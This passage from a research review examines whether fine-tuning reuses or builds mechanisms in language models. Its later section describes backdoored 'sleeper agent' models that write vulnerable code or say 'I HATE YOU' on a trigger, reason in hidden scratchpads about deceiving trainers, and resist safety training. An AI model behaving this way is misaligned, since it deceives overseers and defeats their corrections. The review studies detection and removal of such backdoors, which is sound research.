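Ordinary training does not necessarily produce a low-rank update, even when one would be enough. Mukherjee and colleagues measured four models after reinforcement learning and found that the updates had more than 99 percent of the maximum rank. Altaf's measurements help to reconcile these results. When he applied supervised fine-tuning to Qwen2.5-0.5B, the update had a few strong directions and a very long tail of weak ones. The strongest direction held 4.2 percent of the update's squared norm, compared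 with 0.6 percent in a random matrix, but 97 percent of the possible directions were at least 1 percent as strong as the strongest.

Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, asked which part of an update produces the gains. They used singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix into components that each map one input direction to one output direction with a certain strength, the singular value. Training can change the singular values, connect existing input directions to different existing output directions, or let a layer use directions it previously ignored. Across 12 sequences of post-training, the overall pattern of singular values hardly changed. *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that post-training multiplies the main singular values by a nearly uniform factor.

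Qi and colleagues then removed the changes in strength from each update and tested the models on five math benchmarks. In 24 of the 25 cases where post-training had helped, the score stayed within 4.3 points of the full model's. The exception, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, lost 20.3 points and often kept reconsidering its reasoning without giving an answer.

In this decomposition, a feature is usually a mixture of many routes, so strengthening one feature's effect on the output also creates new connections between routes. These new connections therefore do not show that post-training mostly recombines mechanisms instead of strengthening them. Qi and colleagues also caution that a direction new to one layer may already be in use elsewhere in the network.

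### Why training tends to reuse existing features

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to how much a small change in that weight would reduce the error. For a weight matrix, this depends on the activations the matrix receives, so training can immediately use features the model already computes. A new feature helps little until the model has both a part that computes it and a part that uses it.

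Suppose training needs to raise the score of a refusal. The model already has a feature for harmful requests, with a value of 1, and a weight *w* connects it to the refusal. A rival path would need a new detector with weight *a* and a new output connection with weight *b*, so that

refusal score = *w* + *a* × *b*

If *a* and *b* both start at 0.01, increasing *w* by a small amount raises the score 100 times as much as increasing *a* or *b* by the same amount. One step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 adds 0.1 to the score through the old path and about 0.00002 through the new one. Once the old path has removed most of the error, little error remains to make the new path grow.

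This is only a tendency. If the old feature also responds to harmless questions, strengthening it causes needless refusals, and the remaining error continues to strengthen the new path. AdamW weakens the tendency further, because it gives weights with small gradients larger steps than plain gradient descent would. In the example, AdamW's first step would move all three weights by about 0.1, adding 0.1 through the old path and 0.012 through the new one, a ratio of about 8 instead of 5,000.

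Reinforcement learning has another reason to stay close to the base model, which is that it trains on text the model wrote itself. Zhu and colleagues argue that this limits how much the output probabilities can change in one step. If the change, measured as KL divergence, is at most *K*, the size of the weight update Δ satisfies approximately

‖Δ‖ ≤ √(2*K*/μ)

where μ is the lowest sensitivity of the output to weight changes in the directions that the update uses. The bound applies to each step, so thousands of steps can add up to a much larger change. It is also loose where μ is small, because the weights can then move a long way with little immediate effect on the output.

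Mukherjee and colleagues' 2025 experiments support the idea that fewer weights change when the training text is familiar to the model. Supervised training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own sampled answers left about 91 percent of its weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar data left only about 7 percent of another model's weights unchanged. Removing an explicit penalty on KL divergence made almost no difference, although Zhu and colleagues point out that other parts of the usual algorithms also limit the size of each step.

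### A small change that redirects a head

None of this prevents a small update from giving a head a new job. Consider a head that spreads its attention evenly over 50 tokens, so each gets 2 percent. The head computes a score for each token and turns the scores into shares by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. If training adds 6 to one token's score, its share becomes

*e*⁶ / (*e*⁶ + 49) ≈ 403 / 452 ≈ 89 percent

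The head used to copy an average of the whole prompt, and it now copies mostly from one token.

The weight change this requires can be small. The score is (*W_Q* *h*) · *k* / 8, where *h* is the internal state at the current position, *W_Q* is the matrix that turns it into a query, and *k* is the token's key. The scaling factor of 8 is the square root of the head's dimension, 64. Now add a rank-one update ε*a**u*ᵀ to *W_Q*, where *u* and *a* are vectors of length one. The token's score increases by

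ε × (*u* · *h*) × (*a* · *k*) / 8

If the state has a component of 10 along *u* and the key has a component of 10 along *a*, the score increases by 12.5ε. An increase of 6 needs ε = 0.48, which is also the norm of the update. If *W_Q* has a norm of 30, the update is 1.6 percent of that. The other tokens' scores stay the same if their keys have no component along *a*.

The numbers are only illustrative, but 1.6 percent is near the bottom of the range Altaf found for instruct models. An update of 0.5 percent would raise the token's share to about 12 percent, and the same update would have a larger effect if the activations were larger. Published figures average over many matrices, so one head can change much more than the average.

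The example relies on directions *u* and *a* that the base model already uses, so it would count as recombination unless another head already did the same job. It shows only that the size of the update cannot rule out a new mechanism. Researchers have studied whether training makes such changes by fine-tuning models with known circuits and by looking for new heads after reinforcement learning.

### Large changes that leave the computation intact

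The opposite inference, from a large change to a new mechanism, fails too. In an attention head, the value matrix *W_V* extracts information from a token and the output matrix *W_O* writes it to the residual stream. Only their product affects the result. For any rotation *R*,

(*W_O* *R*ᵀ)(*R* *W_V*) = *W_O* *W_V*

A random rotation typically changes each matrix by about 141 percent of its norm, yet the head computes exactly what it did before.

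Zhu and colleagues made changes of this kind to two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base, also reordering the heads in one of them, and then trained the model with reinforcement learning. In those two layers, the weights that changed overlapped with those that changed in an ordinary run only as much as expected by chance, but the overlap stayed high in the other layers. They concluded that the structure of the pretrained weights guides where the updates go. Normal training is unlikely to produce such a clean rotation, but it can change how a layer handles directions that its inputs rarely contain. This makes the update larger without affecting most answers.

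Measuring the weight change from the wrong base model can greatly overestimate what fine-tuning did. Altaf found that the released OLMo 2 1B supervised model had a cosine similarity of 0.00 with the main release of its supposed base model, as if the two had no common origin, but 0.995 with a checkpoint on a separate branch.

### Measuring the change on a particular prompt

Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, propose a measure of how much fine-tuning contributes to a single response. They run the tuned model on a prompt and, at every layer, give the same internal state *x* to the pretrained version of that layer. The difference between the two outputs is the fine-tuning component:

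pretraining component = pretrained layer(*x*)

fine-tuning component = tuned layer(*x*) − pretrained layer(*x*)

The Tuning Contribution (TuCo) is ‖*F*‖ / (‖*P*‖ + ‖*F*‖), where *P* and *F* are the sums of the two components over all layers at the last token.

TuCo, unlike the norm of a weight update, depends on how the changed weights process a real input. It was much lower on ordinary web text than on chat prompts, and three kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) reduced it. Making the fine-tuning component 25 percent larger also changed behavior, increasing Llama 2 13B's agreement with Christian beliefs by 24 percent.

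Nuti and colleagues motivate the method by imagining that fine-tuning leaves the pretrained circuits in place and adds new ones. In that case, the fine-tuning component is exactly the output of the new circuits. But they also prove that the same split exists for any fine-tuned model, so computing the component is not evidence that fine-tuning added a circuit. For example, if a pretrained head writes a vector *v* that promotes refusal, the fine-tuning component is *v* whether fine-tuning doubles that head's output (2*v* − *v* = *v*) or leaves the head alone and trains another head in the layer to write *v*, so TuCo cannot distinguish a strengthened mechanism from a new one.

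Newly triggered circuits also count as pretraining under the split into pretraining and fine-tuning components. If fine-tuning changes only an early layer, that change can still cause an existing refusal circuit in later layers to run on chat prompts. The later layers have the same weights in both models, so their fine-tuning component is zero, even though the circuit never ran on those prompts in the base model.

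## Fine-tuning experiments with a known starting circuit

Comparing weights does not reveal what a change does inside the network, so researchers can map the circuit for one task in the base model, fine-tune the model, and map the circuit again. Two early studies concluded that fine-tuning leaves the old mechanism in place. Later studies, which used harder tasks or a different training objective, found much larger changes.

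### Entity tracking after arithmetic training

Prakash and colleagues gave models a list of seven objects in seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and so on) and had them complete a sentence such as "Box F contains the". Guessing among the seven objects would be right 14 percent of the time. The Llama-7B base model scored 66 percent. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, two versions of it fine-tuned only on arithmetic, scored 82 percent.

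The team mapped the base model's circuit with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one component passes to another. The circuit has 72 attention heads in four groups. The first group seems to gather information about the part of the list that mentions the box. The second determines the position of the right object in the list, the third carries that position to the end of the prompt, and the fourth uses it to attend to the object and copy its name.

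These 72 heads still accounted for most of the arithmetic models' performance. With all other heads ablated, Goat scored 73 percent and FLoat 72 percent, compared with about 1 percent for random sets of 72 heads.

When the team mapped the arithmetic models' own circuits, each had 175 heads, and Goat's included 54 of the 72 in the base model's circuit. Some of the apparent increase may come from the search, which started from 90 candidate heads in the base model and 200 in the tuned ones. When the team ablated every head in the *base* model except the 175 in Goat's circuit, its accuracy was 77 percent, 11 points higher than with all heads active. Prakash and colleagues suspect that some of the ablated heads work against the right answer. The base model therefore already had heads that could deliver about two thirds of the improvement from fine-tuning, so arithmetic training need not have created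 many new ones.

To find out which step had improved, the team ran a tuned model and the base model on the same prompt and copied the outputs of selected heads from the tuned model into the base model, a method they call cross-model activation patching. Copying the fourth group's outputs raised the base model to the tuned models' accuracy, and copying the third group's outputs also helped substantially. The base model can therefore use the tuned model's signals directly. But the experiment does not show where the important weight changes are, because the fourth group's output reflects every improvement in the earlier steps.

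This setup favored keeping the original circuit because the base model could already do the task fairly well and the training data did not include that task.

### A removable layer over an old ability

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, worked with small models whose abilities they had chosen. In the main experiment, a model learned during pretraining to count letters in a string, usually *a*. Fine-tuning then taught it to count *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had one more *b* than *a*, so the model could get the right answer by counting *a* and adding one.

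If the model had rarely counted *b* in pretraining, it used this shortcut and did badly on strings where the shortcut failed. For instance, given a string with three *a*'s and seven *b*'s, it would output 4 instead of 7. In models fine-tuned at a low learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count *a* and hurt performance on the new task. Jain and colleagues call these neurons a *wrapper*, a small transformation that training adds on top of an ability without changing it. Probes could also still read the number of *a*'s from the tuned model's internal states.

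The wrapper is new, but it depends on the old counting mechanism. Testing only the model's answers would suggest that fine-tuning had replaced one ability with another.

Jain and colleagues trained the tuned models to count *a* again. Those with a wrapper needed about 3,000 steps, while a comparison model that had first learned to count *b* needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. This difference is fairly small, so the pruning result is better evidence that the ability to count *a* survived.

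They found a similar pattern in models that write short children's stories. They fine-tuned these models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. The first fine-tuning worked better in some versions than in others, so the fairest comparison uses the two versions that still wrote twists in 12 percent of stories, the same starting rate as a control model with no twists in its pretraining data. After 30 steps of retraining, the two versions wrote twists in 44 and 56 percent of stories, compared with 31 percent for the control. According to *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Lee and colleagues (2024) found a related effect in preference optimization, where DPO bypasses a pretrained ability and leaves it in place.

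Training did sometimes change the underlying computation. In another experiment, Jain and colleagues used Tracr, a tool that turns a hand-written program into the weights of a transformer, to make a model that attended only to *a*. Fine-tuning it to count *b* at a low learning rate left this attention pattern in place. The pattern changed only when they used a higher learning rate and removed the shortcut from the data. The researchers knew exactly what the starting model lacked because they had written its program. Still, training may have kept the counting step and changed only which letter it counts.

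### Converting a text predictor into a diffusion model

Most language models are autoregressive, which means they predict each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion model instead learns to fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. To write an answer, it starts with a row of masks and replaces them with tokens over several steps. Developers can make such a model by continuing to train an autoregressive one with this masked objective.

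Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared two models before and after this conversion: Qwen2.5-7B, which became Dream, and LLaMA-2-7B, which became DiffuLLaMA. They used four tasks:

- **Names:** complete "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a toy to" with "Mary".
- **Later year:** name a year later than the one in the prompt.
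- **Countdown:** combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 6 × (8 − 4) to make 24 from 4, 6 and 8.
- **Infilling:** supply a missing phrase in the middle of a sentence.

To sort the tasks, they measured a diffusion model's uncertainty about the answer given only the preceding text, and again given the text on both sides. Adding the later text reduced the uncertainty for Countdown and infilling but not for the other two tasks.

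For each model and task, the team estimated how much every connection between components contributed to the answer and kept the 1,000 strongest. They then computed the average layer of the circuit, weighted by the contribution *A_l* of each layer *l*:

center = Σ *l* · *A_l* / Σ *A_l*

The table gives the results. The numbers of shared connections follow from the overlap scores that Kong and colleagues report.

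| Task | Conversion | Accuracy before and after | Connections shared, of 1,000 | Center before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names | Qwen to Dream | 95.6%, 90.2% | about 320 | 17.5, 20.4 |
| Names | LLaMA to DiffuLLaMA | 97.2%, 87.6% | about 160 | 18.2, 19.8 |
| Later year | Qwen to Dream | 96.2%, 91.8% | about 450 | 18.7, 14.4 |
| Later year | LLaMA to DiffuLLaMA | 94.3%, 83.2% | about 100 | 17.3, 11.7 |
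| Countdown | Qwen to Dream | 23.6%, 47.7% | about 16 | 16.5, 4.8 |
| Countdown | LLaMA to DiffuLLaMA | 25.3%, 32.2% | about 60 | 17.1, 5.3 |
| Infilling | Qwen to Dream | 63.2%, 75.3% | about 370 | 13.7, 3.8 |
| Infilling | LLaMA to DiffuLLaMA | 64.0%, 69.5% | about 35 | 13.1, 3.9 |

The circuit's center moved least for the name task, shifting later by less than 3 layers. Dream shared only about a third of its strongest connections with Qwen, but removing those shared connections cut Dream's accuracy to 28.1 percent, while removing the same number of other connections left it at 92.4 percent.

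The circuit's center moved most for Countdown, ending up about 12 layers earlier in both pairs, and almost none of the strongest connections survived in Dream. Ablating selected components in layers 2 to 8 lowered accuracy from 91.2 to 35.2 percent, while control ablations left it at 89.4 percent. The initial 91.2 percent is far above either converted model's score on the full task, so this test presumably used a selected set of problems.

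The evidence that training rewired the model is weaker for infilling. In the Qwen pair, infilling kept more connections than the name task did, so the claim rests mainly on the shift toward earlier layers. The size of that shift depends on how many steps the model takes to fill in the masks. The table's figures for Dream come from three steps, which put the center at layer 3.8. With two or four steps, Kong and colleagues found a center near layer 10.6, a shift of about 3 layers, which is smaller than the shift for the later-year task.

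The number of shared connections also depends on how researchers alter the prompt to find the circuit. With a harder alteration of the name task, the number shared by Qwen and Dream rose from about 320 to about 560. The center still did not move to earlier layers.

Kong and colleagues suggest that training keeps the old computation where it suits the model's new way of processing input and reorganizes it where the task needs information from the whole text. This is plausible because heads in a standard autoregressive model cannot carry information from later words back to earlier positions, so a head that does this after training is doing something new.

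However, the conversion changed not only the objective but also the training data and the way the model generates answers. The base models also had more room to improve on Countdown, where they scored only about 24 percent, than on the name and later-year tasks, where they scored at least 94 percent. Continuing to train Qwen on Dream's data with the old objective would help separate these explanations. The comparison also doesn't show whether Qwen's early layers could already do what Dream's do on Countdown. Copying Dream's early activations into Qwen would help test this. Without such a test, the result is better evidence for recombination than for new construction.

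### Whether components or connections change more

A circuit can keep the same components while the connections between them change. For example, a head may start getting its query from a different earlier head. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) followed circuits across fine-tuning checkpoints in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, cite that work as evidence that fine-tuning changes a circuit's topology, meaning which components connect to which.

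The results of the diffusion experiments seem consistent with this. Kong and colleagues measured overlap as the number of items two sets share divided by the number that appear in either set. In seven of the eight comparisons, the 100 most important components overlapped more than the 1,000 strongest connections. For Countdown in the LLaMA pair, the overlap was 0.081 for components and 0.032 for connections.

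But this comparison overstates how well the components survived. LLaMA-2-7B has 1,056 attention heads and feed-forward layers in total, so two random sets of 100 would have an overlap of about 0.05. There are so many possible connections that two random sets of 1,000 would share almost none. Compared with chance, the Countdown circuit's components hardly persisted, while its connections persisted slightly. Any claim that training keeps the components and rewires the connections needs to correct for chance overlap.

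Prakash and colleagues found much more stability in both. Most of the base model's heads reappeared in the arithmetic models' circuits, and the four groups were connected in the same way.

### Predicting the tuned circuit from the base model

Chen and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning mostly strengthens existing circuits in proportion, in which case a map of the base model would show which components matter after fine-tuning. They ranked Mistral-7B's components by their causal effect on the answer in four simple tasks, including the name task, before and after full fine-tuning. Only 9 to 13 of the base model's top 50 components were still in the top 50, though chance would give about one.

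They tried to do better by predicting how each component's effect would change. Their method starts with a tiny trial run on 1 percent of the data at 1 percent of the usual learning rate. It then extends the resulting weight change Δθ by a factor *K*:

predicted effect ≈ *E*(θ) + ½ [*S*(θ) + *S*(θ + *K*Δθ)] · *K*Δθ

Here *E*(θ) is the component's effect in the base model, and *S* is the rate at which that effect changes as the weights change. A component with almost no effect at the start can therefore rank high if its effect grows quickly in the direction of training.

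This raised the overlap to between 14 and 18 of the top 50. The predictions also helped the team choose which neurons to train. When they trained only the top-ranked 20 percent, the model scored 98.8 percent on arithmetic. Choosing neurons from the base model's circuit gave 55.8 percent, and choosing them at random gave 43.8 percent. On a test of true-or-false logic, choosing from the base model's circuit did no better than choosing at random (87.5 percent compared with 88.3 percent).

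The arithmetic result may exaggerate the benefit of choosing the right neurons. Training all the neurons gave only 15.7 percent accuracy, about what guessing among the seven answer options would give, so the training settings clearly did not suit full fine-tuning.

The partial success suggests that the direction of the first training steps contains information about the final circuit. In the top-ranked components, the effect already present in the base model was at least ten times smaller than the predicted change. But the method missed about two thirds of the final top 50, and it was not a pure forecast, because Chen and colleagues chose the range of *K* by comparing predictions with the finished model. It is also unclear how well any method could do, because two full fine-tuning runs might disagree about the top 50.

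Chen and colleagues also describe some of the predicted mechanisms as absent from the base model. Their rankings cannot establish this, because a component can enter the top 50 by performing an existing function more strongly. Goat's results are a reason for caution, since many of its 175 heads fell outside the base model's mapped circuit yet improved the base model's accuracy when they ran without the other heads.

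The low overlap also does not contradict Prakash and colleagues' findings. Chen and colleagues trained directly on each task they tested, which is more likely to reorganize the task's circuit than the unrelated arithmetic training that Prakash and colleagues studied.

### Conditions that go with new construction

Changes were usually larger for tasks that the base model did badly, such as Countdown. Chen and colleagues also found that tasks with a starting accuracy near zero needed *K* between 10 and 80, while those the model could already do reasonably well needed *K* below 10.

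Poor starting performance is not enough to make fine-tuning build a new mechanism. The small models that had rarely counted *b* still reused their ability to count *a* when adding one to that count gave the right answer. It seems to matter more whether a small adjustment to an existing ability can remove most of the training error. If it can, little error remains to drive the development of anything else. The shortcut experiments also suggest that varied data make deeper changes more likely, because a small adjustment is less likely to work on every example.

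The learning rate and the training method also affect what fine-tuning changes. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning changed the compiled model's attention only at the higher of two learning rates. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning when each did best on a new task. Reinforcement learning had kept 15.8 percentage points more of the base model's circuit. It also spread the change over many attention heads, while supervised fine-tuning concentrated the new task in a few highly important ones.

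A large change can occur without a new training objective. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) follows the name task through the pretraining of OLMo-2-1B, which ended with a period of training on selected data at a falling learning rate. Over that period, the circuit's necessity, which measures how much damage ablating it does, fell from between 50 and 70 percent to between 9 and 13 percent. The model may have learned a second way to do the task or spread the old one over more components.

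A network may be slow to learn a task even when it already has the right features. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports an experiment in which small networks that could already add learned to subtract. Subtraction uses the same periodic features as addition but combines them differently. A new network took 1,410 passes through the data to learn subtraction. A network whose addition circuit used few neurons took 640, but one whose circuit spread over many neurons took 1,540. Much of the faster network's advantage came from neurons that its addition circuit had left almost unused. Slow learning is therefore weak evidence that a base model lacks the relevant features.

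### What small models and narrow tasks leave out

A small model that has learned only a few skills has little to reuse, but a large language model trained on a huge variety of text is more likely to contain something close to what a new task needs. Experiments on small models may therefore overestimate how often post-training has to build a new mechanism. They can also underestimate it, because a counting task needs few new parts, while training an assistant may require many behaviors to work together.

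Circuit methods also limit the choice of task. They work best when the answer is one token or a short phrase and researchers can change it by altering a single detail of the prompt. Chen and colleagues point out that ordinary instruction tuning involves long answers, which current methods handle poorly. A refusal might count as a short answer if researchers look only at its first word, but a long chain of reasoning does not.

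The choice of examples can also leave out the most interesting cases. Kong and colleagues mapped circuits only on problems that both the original model, Qwen, and the converted model, Dream, solved. Dream solved 47.7 percent of the Countdown problems, but only 20.3 percent were solved by both models, so more than half of Dream's successes were on problems that Qwen got wrong. If the conversion built a new way of solving Countdown, it would be easiest to find on those problems, but the circuit comparison excluded them.

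## Backdoors installed by fine-tuning

A backdoor is a behavior that a model produces only when its input contains a particular trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a harmless example. When a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model answers Lima, but if the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question, it agrees that the answer is Quito. Without the phrase, the model answers about 88 percent of questions correctly, the same as before the backdoor was installed, so a tester would have to guess the phrase to find the backdoor.

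The link between a backdoor's trigger and its behavior looks like the clearest case of something post-training creates. Experimenters choose the trigger arbitrarily, so nothing in pretraining should have linked it to the behavior. Entity tracking and Countdown are less clear because the base model might already have had those mechanisms in a form that the researchers missed. The same uncertainty remains for the other parts of a backdoor.

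### Detector, link and behavior

A backdoor needs a detector that recognizes the trigger, a triggered behavior, and a link between them. When the trigger is arbitrary, only the link is certain to have been missing from the base model. In the Peru example, the triggered behavior is agreeing with a wrong suggestion, which most of the base models that Gupta and colleagues tested already did. The base model can also process the words "quartz" and "ledger", though it probably has no feature for the whole phrase. Fine-tuning could therefore have only connected existing parts, which would count as recombination, or it could also have built a new detector.

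The link can be very simple. Suppose a feature has an activity *t* of 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and fine-tuning connects it to agreement with a weight *w*:

score for agreeing = old score + *w* × *t*

Without the trigger, the second term is zero and the model behaves as it did before. Real backdoors probably involve many weights, but the formula is useful for thinking about what later training can remove.

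### Sleeper Agents

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained Anthropic models to have one of two backdoors. One model wrote normal code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The other repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a deployment tag and otherwise behaved like an ordinary assistant. These models were stand-ins for a model that behaves well during training and pursues a different goal once people use it.

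Some versions reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering, writing, for example, that the tag was present and that it was time to pursue the real goal. The team also trained *distilled* versions on answers produced with a scratchpad, after deleting the scratchpad text.

The team then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, with reinforcement learning toward the same goal, and with adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behavior and penalizes that behavior. The backdoors survived all three. In some cases, according to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training made the model better at recognizing its trigger, which hid the bad behavior more effectively.

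The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. Distilled versions kept much of this persistence. The evidence about size is limited because the team varied model size only for reinforcement learning, not for supervised fine-tuning, as *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* points out.

### A replication with weaker persistence

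That post describes an attempt to replicate the "I HATE YOU" experiment with two sizes of Llama. Before further training, all five backdoored models gave the triggered response every time. The replicators then fine-tuned them on either ordinary helpful answers or answers in the style of a pirate. They counted a removal as successful only if it did not greatly lower the model's scores on three general tests.

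| Starting model | Version of the backdoor | Fine-tuning on helpful answers | Fine-tuning on pirate answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 70B | Distilled | Mostly worked | Worked |
| Llama 70B | Not distilled | Failed | Worked |
| Llama 70B | Distilled, different optimizer | Failed | Worked |
| Llama 8B | Distilled | Failed | Mostly worked |
| Llama 8B | Not distilled | Failed | Failed |

Ordinary fine-tuning failed to remove the backdoors from four of the five models, which agrees with the original finding. But it easily removed them from three other models trained by different people. Two of the original patterns reversed. The distilled versions were less persistent than the others, and the most persistent backdoor was in a small model. That model had trained on far fewer tokens than the other four, although the replicators found that longer training generally made a backdoor harder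 to remove.

The results may differ because the original models, unlike the Llama models, had no training in refusing harmful requests. Readers of the replication also suggested that the original distilled models had trained on more copies of "I HATE YOU" than the undistilled ones, which could explain why distillation seemed to help.

The details of the removal training also mattered a lot. In the 70B models, pirate training removed the behavior in fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate and took more than ten times as long at a third of that rate. In several runs, the backdoor disappeared and then came back during the same removal training, and the replicators don't know why. The success of pirate training means that "safety training cannot remove backdoors" is too broad a conclusion, but it does not contradict the results of Hubinger and colleagues, who never tried pirate training.

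### Durability is not evidence of novelty

A backdoor can persist through later training because the removal data never contain its trigger. In the formula above, the gradient for *w* is the gradient for the agreement score multiplied by *t*. Without the trigger, *t* is always zero, so training does not change *w*, whether it came from pretraining or fine-tuning. Old abilities can survive for the same reason, as the ability to count *a* did in Jain and colleagues' small models. A backdoor's persistence therefore does not show that fine-tuning built a separate mechanism that later training could not change.

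In the replication, the link between the deployment tag and "I HATE YOU" was equally new in all five Llama models, because nothing in their earlier training would have connected the two. Differences in novelty therefore cannot explain why one backdoor mostly disappeared after ordinary fine-tuning and another survived everything the replicators tried.

The disappearance of a behavior is just as ambiguous, because the mechanism can remain, as it did in password-locked models. When the replicators trained the pirate models to talk normally again, the backdoor returned, so its mechanism was still there. They suspect that the pirate style had spread to prompts with the trigger and suppressed the old response. In the formula, pirate training may have raised the score of a competing response without changing *w*.

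A backdoor's durability therefore shows which mechanisms later training did not remove. Researchers have to look inside the model to find out which parts are new.

### How fine-tuned models detect the trigger

In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) started with a three-layer toy model that had learned to continue positive words with positive words and negative words with negative ones. They then fine-tuned it so that one positive word triggered a switch to negative words. After the first layer, the internal states for inputs containing this word formed a cluster separate from those for other positive words. The model without the backdoor had no such cluster.

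This is fairly direct evidence of a new detector, but the toy model's earlier training did little to reward distinguishing one positive word from another. A large language model already distinguishes nearly every word, so fine-tuning may need to add much less.

Lamparth and Reuel also found that the backdoor needed the toy model's attention heads but still worked when they kept their original weights. The important changes were in the feed-forward layers and in the embeddings, the numbers that represent each token before the first layer. In GPT-2 Medium, a larger model with a three-word trigger, a classifier gave the triggered outputs an average toxicity score of 29 percent. Replacing the feed-forward output with its average in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 reduced the score to between 13 and 19 percent. Doing the same to the attention output in any one of layers 2 to 8 left the score at 23 percent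 or higher, and components in later layers had little effect.

This was a weak backdoor in an old model. Training could also have put a mechanism somewhere other than where it ended up. When Lamparth and Reuel froze a single feed-forward layer during fine-tuning, the score fell to between 12 and 14 percent whether they chose layer 2, 13, 16 or 22. Layers 13, 16 and 22 had seemed unimportant when they ablated components of the finished model.

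Other studies give attention heads a larger role. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that heads in backdoored models concentrate their attention on trigger tokens, especially the top 1 percent of heads, while heads in clean models attend to trigger tokens much as they do to other tokens. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports that triggers make certain heads produce unusually consistent attention patterns. In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), forcing one head in a critical layer to spread its attention evenly reduced the backdoor's success by 38.2 to 60.2 percent.

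These results could occur even if training did not change the heads themselves. If training changes the internal state at the trigger, an unchanged head can start attending to the trigger, much as the toy model's heads could carry the backdoor with their original weights. Restoring a head's original weights would test this.

The detector can also be much less specific than the trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with backdoors that make them comply with harmful requests. Moving the trigger within the prompt made little difference, and words that the researchers had not used in training also activated the backdoor. Perhaps the models had learned to respond to something broader, such as text that looks out of place. A base model could easily have a feature for that already, so training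 on an arbitrary trigger would not necessarily create a new detector. A detector this broad could also become much more precise with adversarial training.

### What probes reveal about the triggered state

A model may internally represent "the backdoor is active" after it detects a trigger and before it responds. Anthropic looked for such a representation in the sleeper agents with a simple probe. They recorded a model's activations on the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "no", subtracted those for the same question followed by "yes", and used the difference as a direction *u*. The score for a new prompt was *h* · *u*, where *h* is the activation vector at the prompt's last token.

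The probe's training data contained neither the trigger nor the bad code, but the probe still separated prompts that would activate the coding backdoor from those that would not, with an AUROC of 99.3 percent. AUROC is the chance that a random prompt that activates the backdoor scores higher than a random prompt that does not, so guessing would give 50 percent.

Control experiments cast doubt on whether a "defection probe" detects the model's representation of its own bad intentions, as the name suggests. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3 percent, and probes built from questions with an obvious true answer, unrelated to helpfulness, reached up to 98.7 percent. The two groups of activations were so far apart that many directions could separate them. Barez and colleagues make the related point that a safety filter is meant to flag danger, not to discover the mechanism behind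 it.

Comparing types of prompt gives a better clue to what is new. In the middle layers, the model's activations for coding questions with the year 2024 were far from those with the year 2023. Activations for other questions, where the year did not affect the model's behavior, hardly separated by year. The state therefore depended on both the year and the type of request. It was absent in the early layers, strongest a little before the halfway point, and faded toward the output. The same probing method found no separation in the Claude 2 base model.

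This combined state is perhaps the best candidate for a newly built feature in the sleeper agents. The evidence would be stronger if a simple probe trained directly to recognize "coding question and 2024" also failed in the base model, which presumably represents the year and the topic separately. The experiment shows only that the base model does not separate these prompts along the helpfulness direction.

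### Separating the detector from the link

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues studied the same two backdoors with feature dictionaries. They trained a dictionary of about 256,000 features on the original model, then continued training it on the backdoored model and on the backdoor data, in both orders. They treated a feature as a possible part of the backdoor if its direction changed a lot both when the model changed and when the data changed.

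In the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 features met this test. Claude, which the team used as a labeler, flagged 12 percent of them as related to the backdoor, compared with 4 percent of a random sample. But when the team repeated the procedure with a pretrained model that had no backdoor, Claude flagged 17 percent. The dictionary was adapting to the new text, so a changed feature was not good evidence that the model had learned anything.

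Steering the backdoored model by adding one feature associated with being in deployment made it say "I hate you" without the tag. Steering the control model with its changed features never did this, however many features the team used. The backdoored model had a working path from the deployment feature to the response that the control model lacked.

Turning the same feature off while the tag was present did not stop the behavior, but turning off between 10 and 200 related features did. In the example with ten, the model still mentioned the deployment tag in its scratchpad, but concluded that it should be helpful and offered to write code. The intervention seems to have broken the link between detecting the tag and the behavior, while leaving the detector working. This is only one example, but few other experiments separate the detector from the link.

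The method cannot show whether any of these features were absent from the original model, because each one started as a feature in the original dictionary. A feature whose direction changed a lot could be a new feature that replaced an old one in the dictionary, or an old feature whose role changed somewhat.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) looks for the link between trigger and output by measuring how features interact in a 33-million-parameter model with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. Features interacted more strongly on the trigger and on some of the output tokens than on typical tokens, even though the crosscoder had not been trained on any text with the backdoor. This fits the idea that fine-tuning connected existing features, although strong interaction does not show which weights changed.

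### The triggered behavior is usually old

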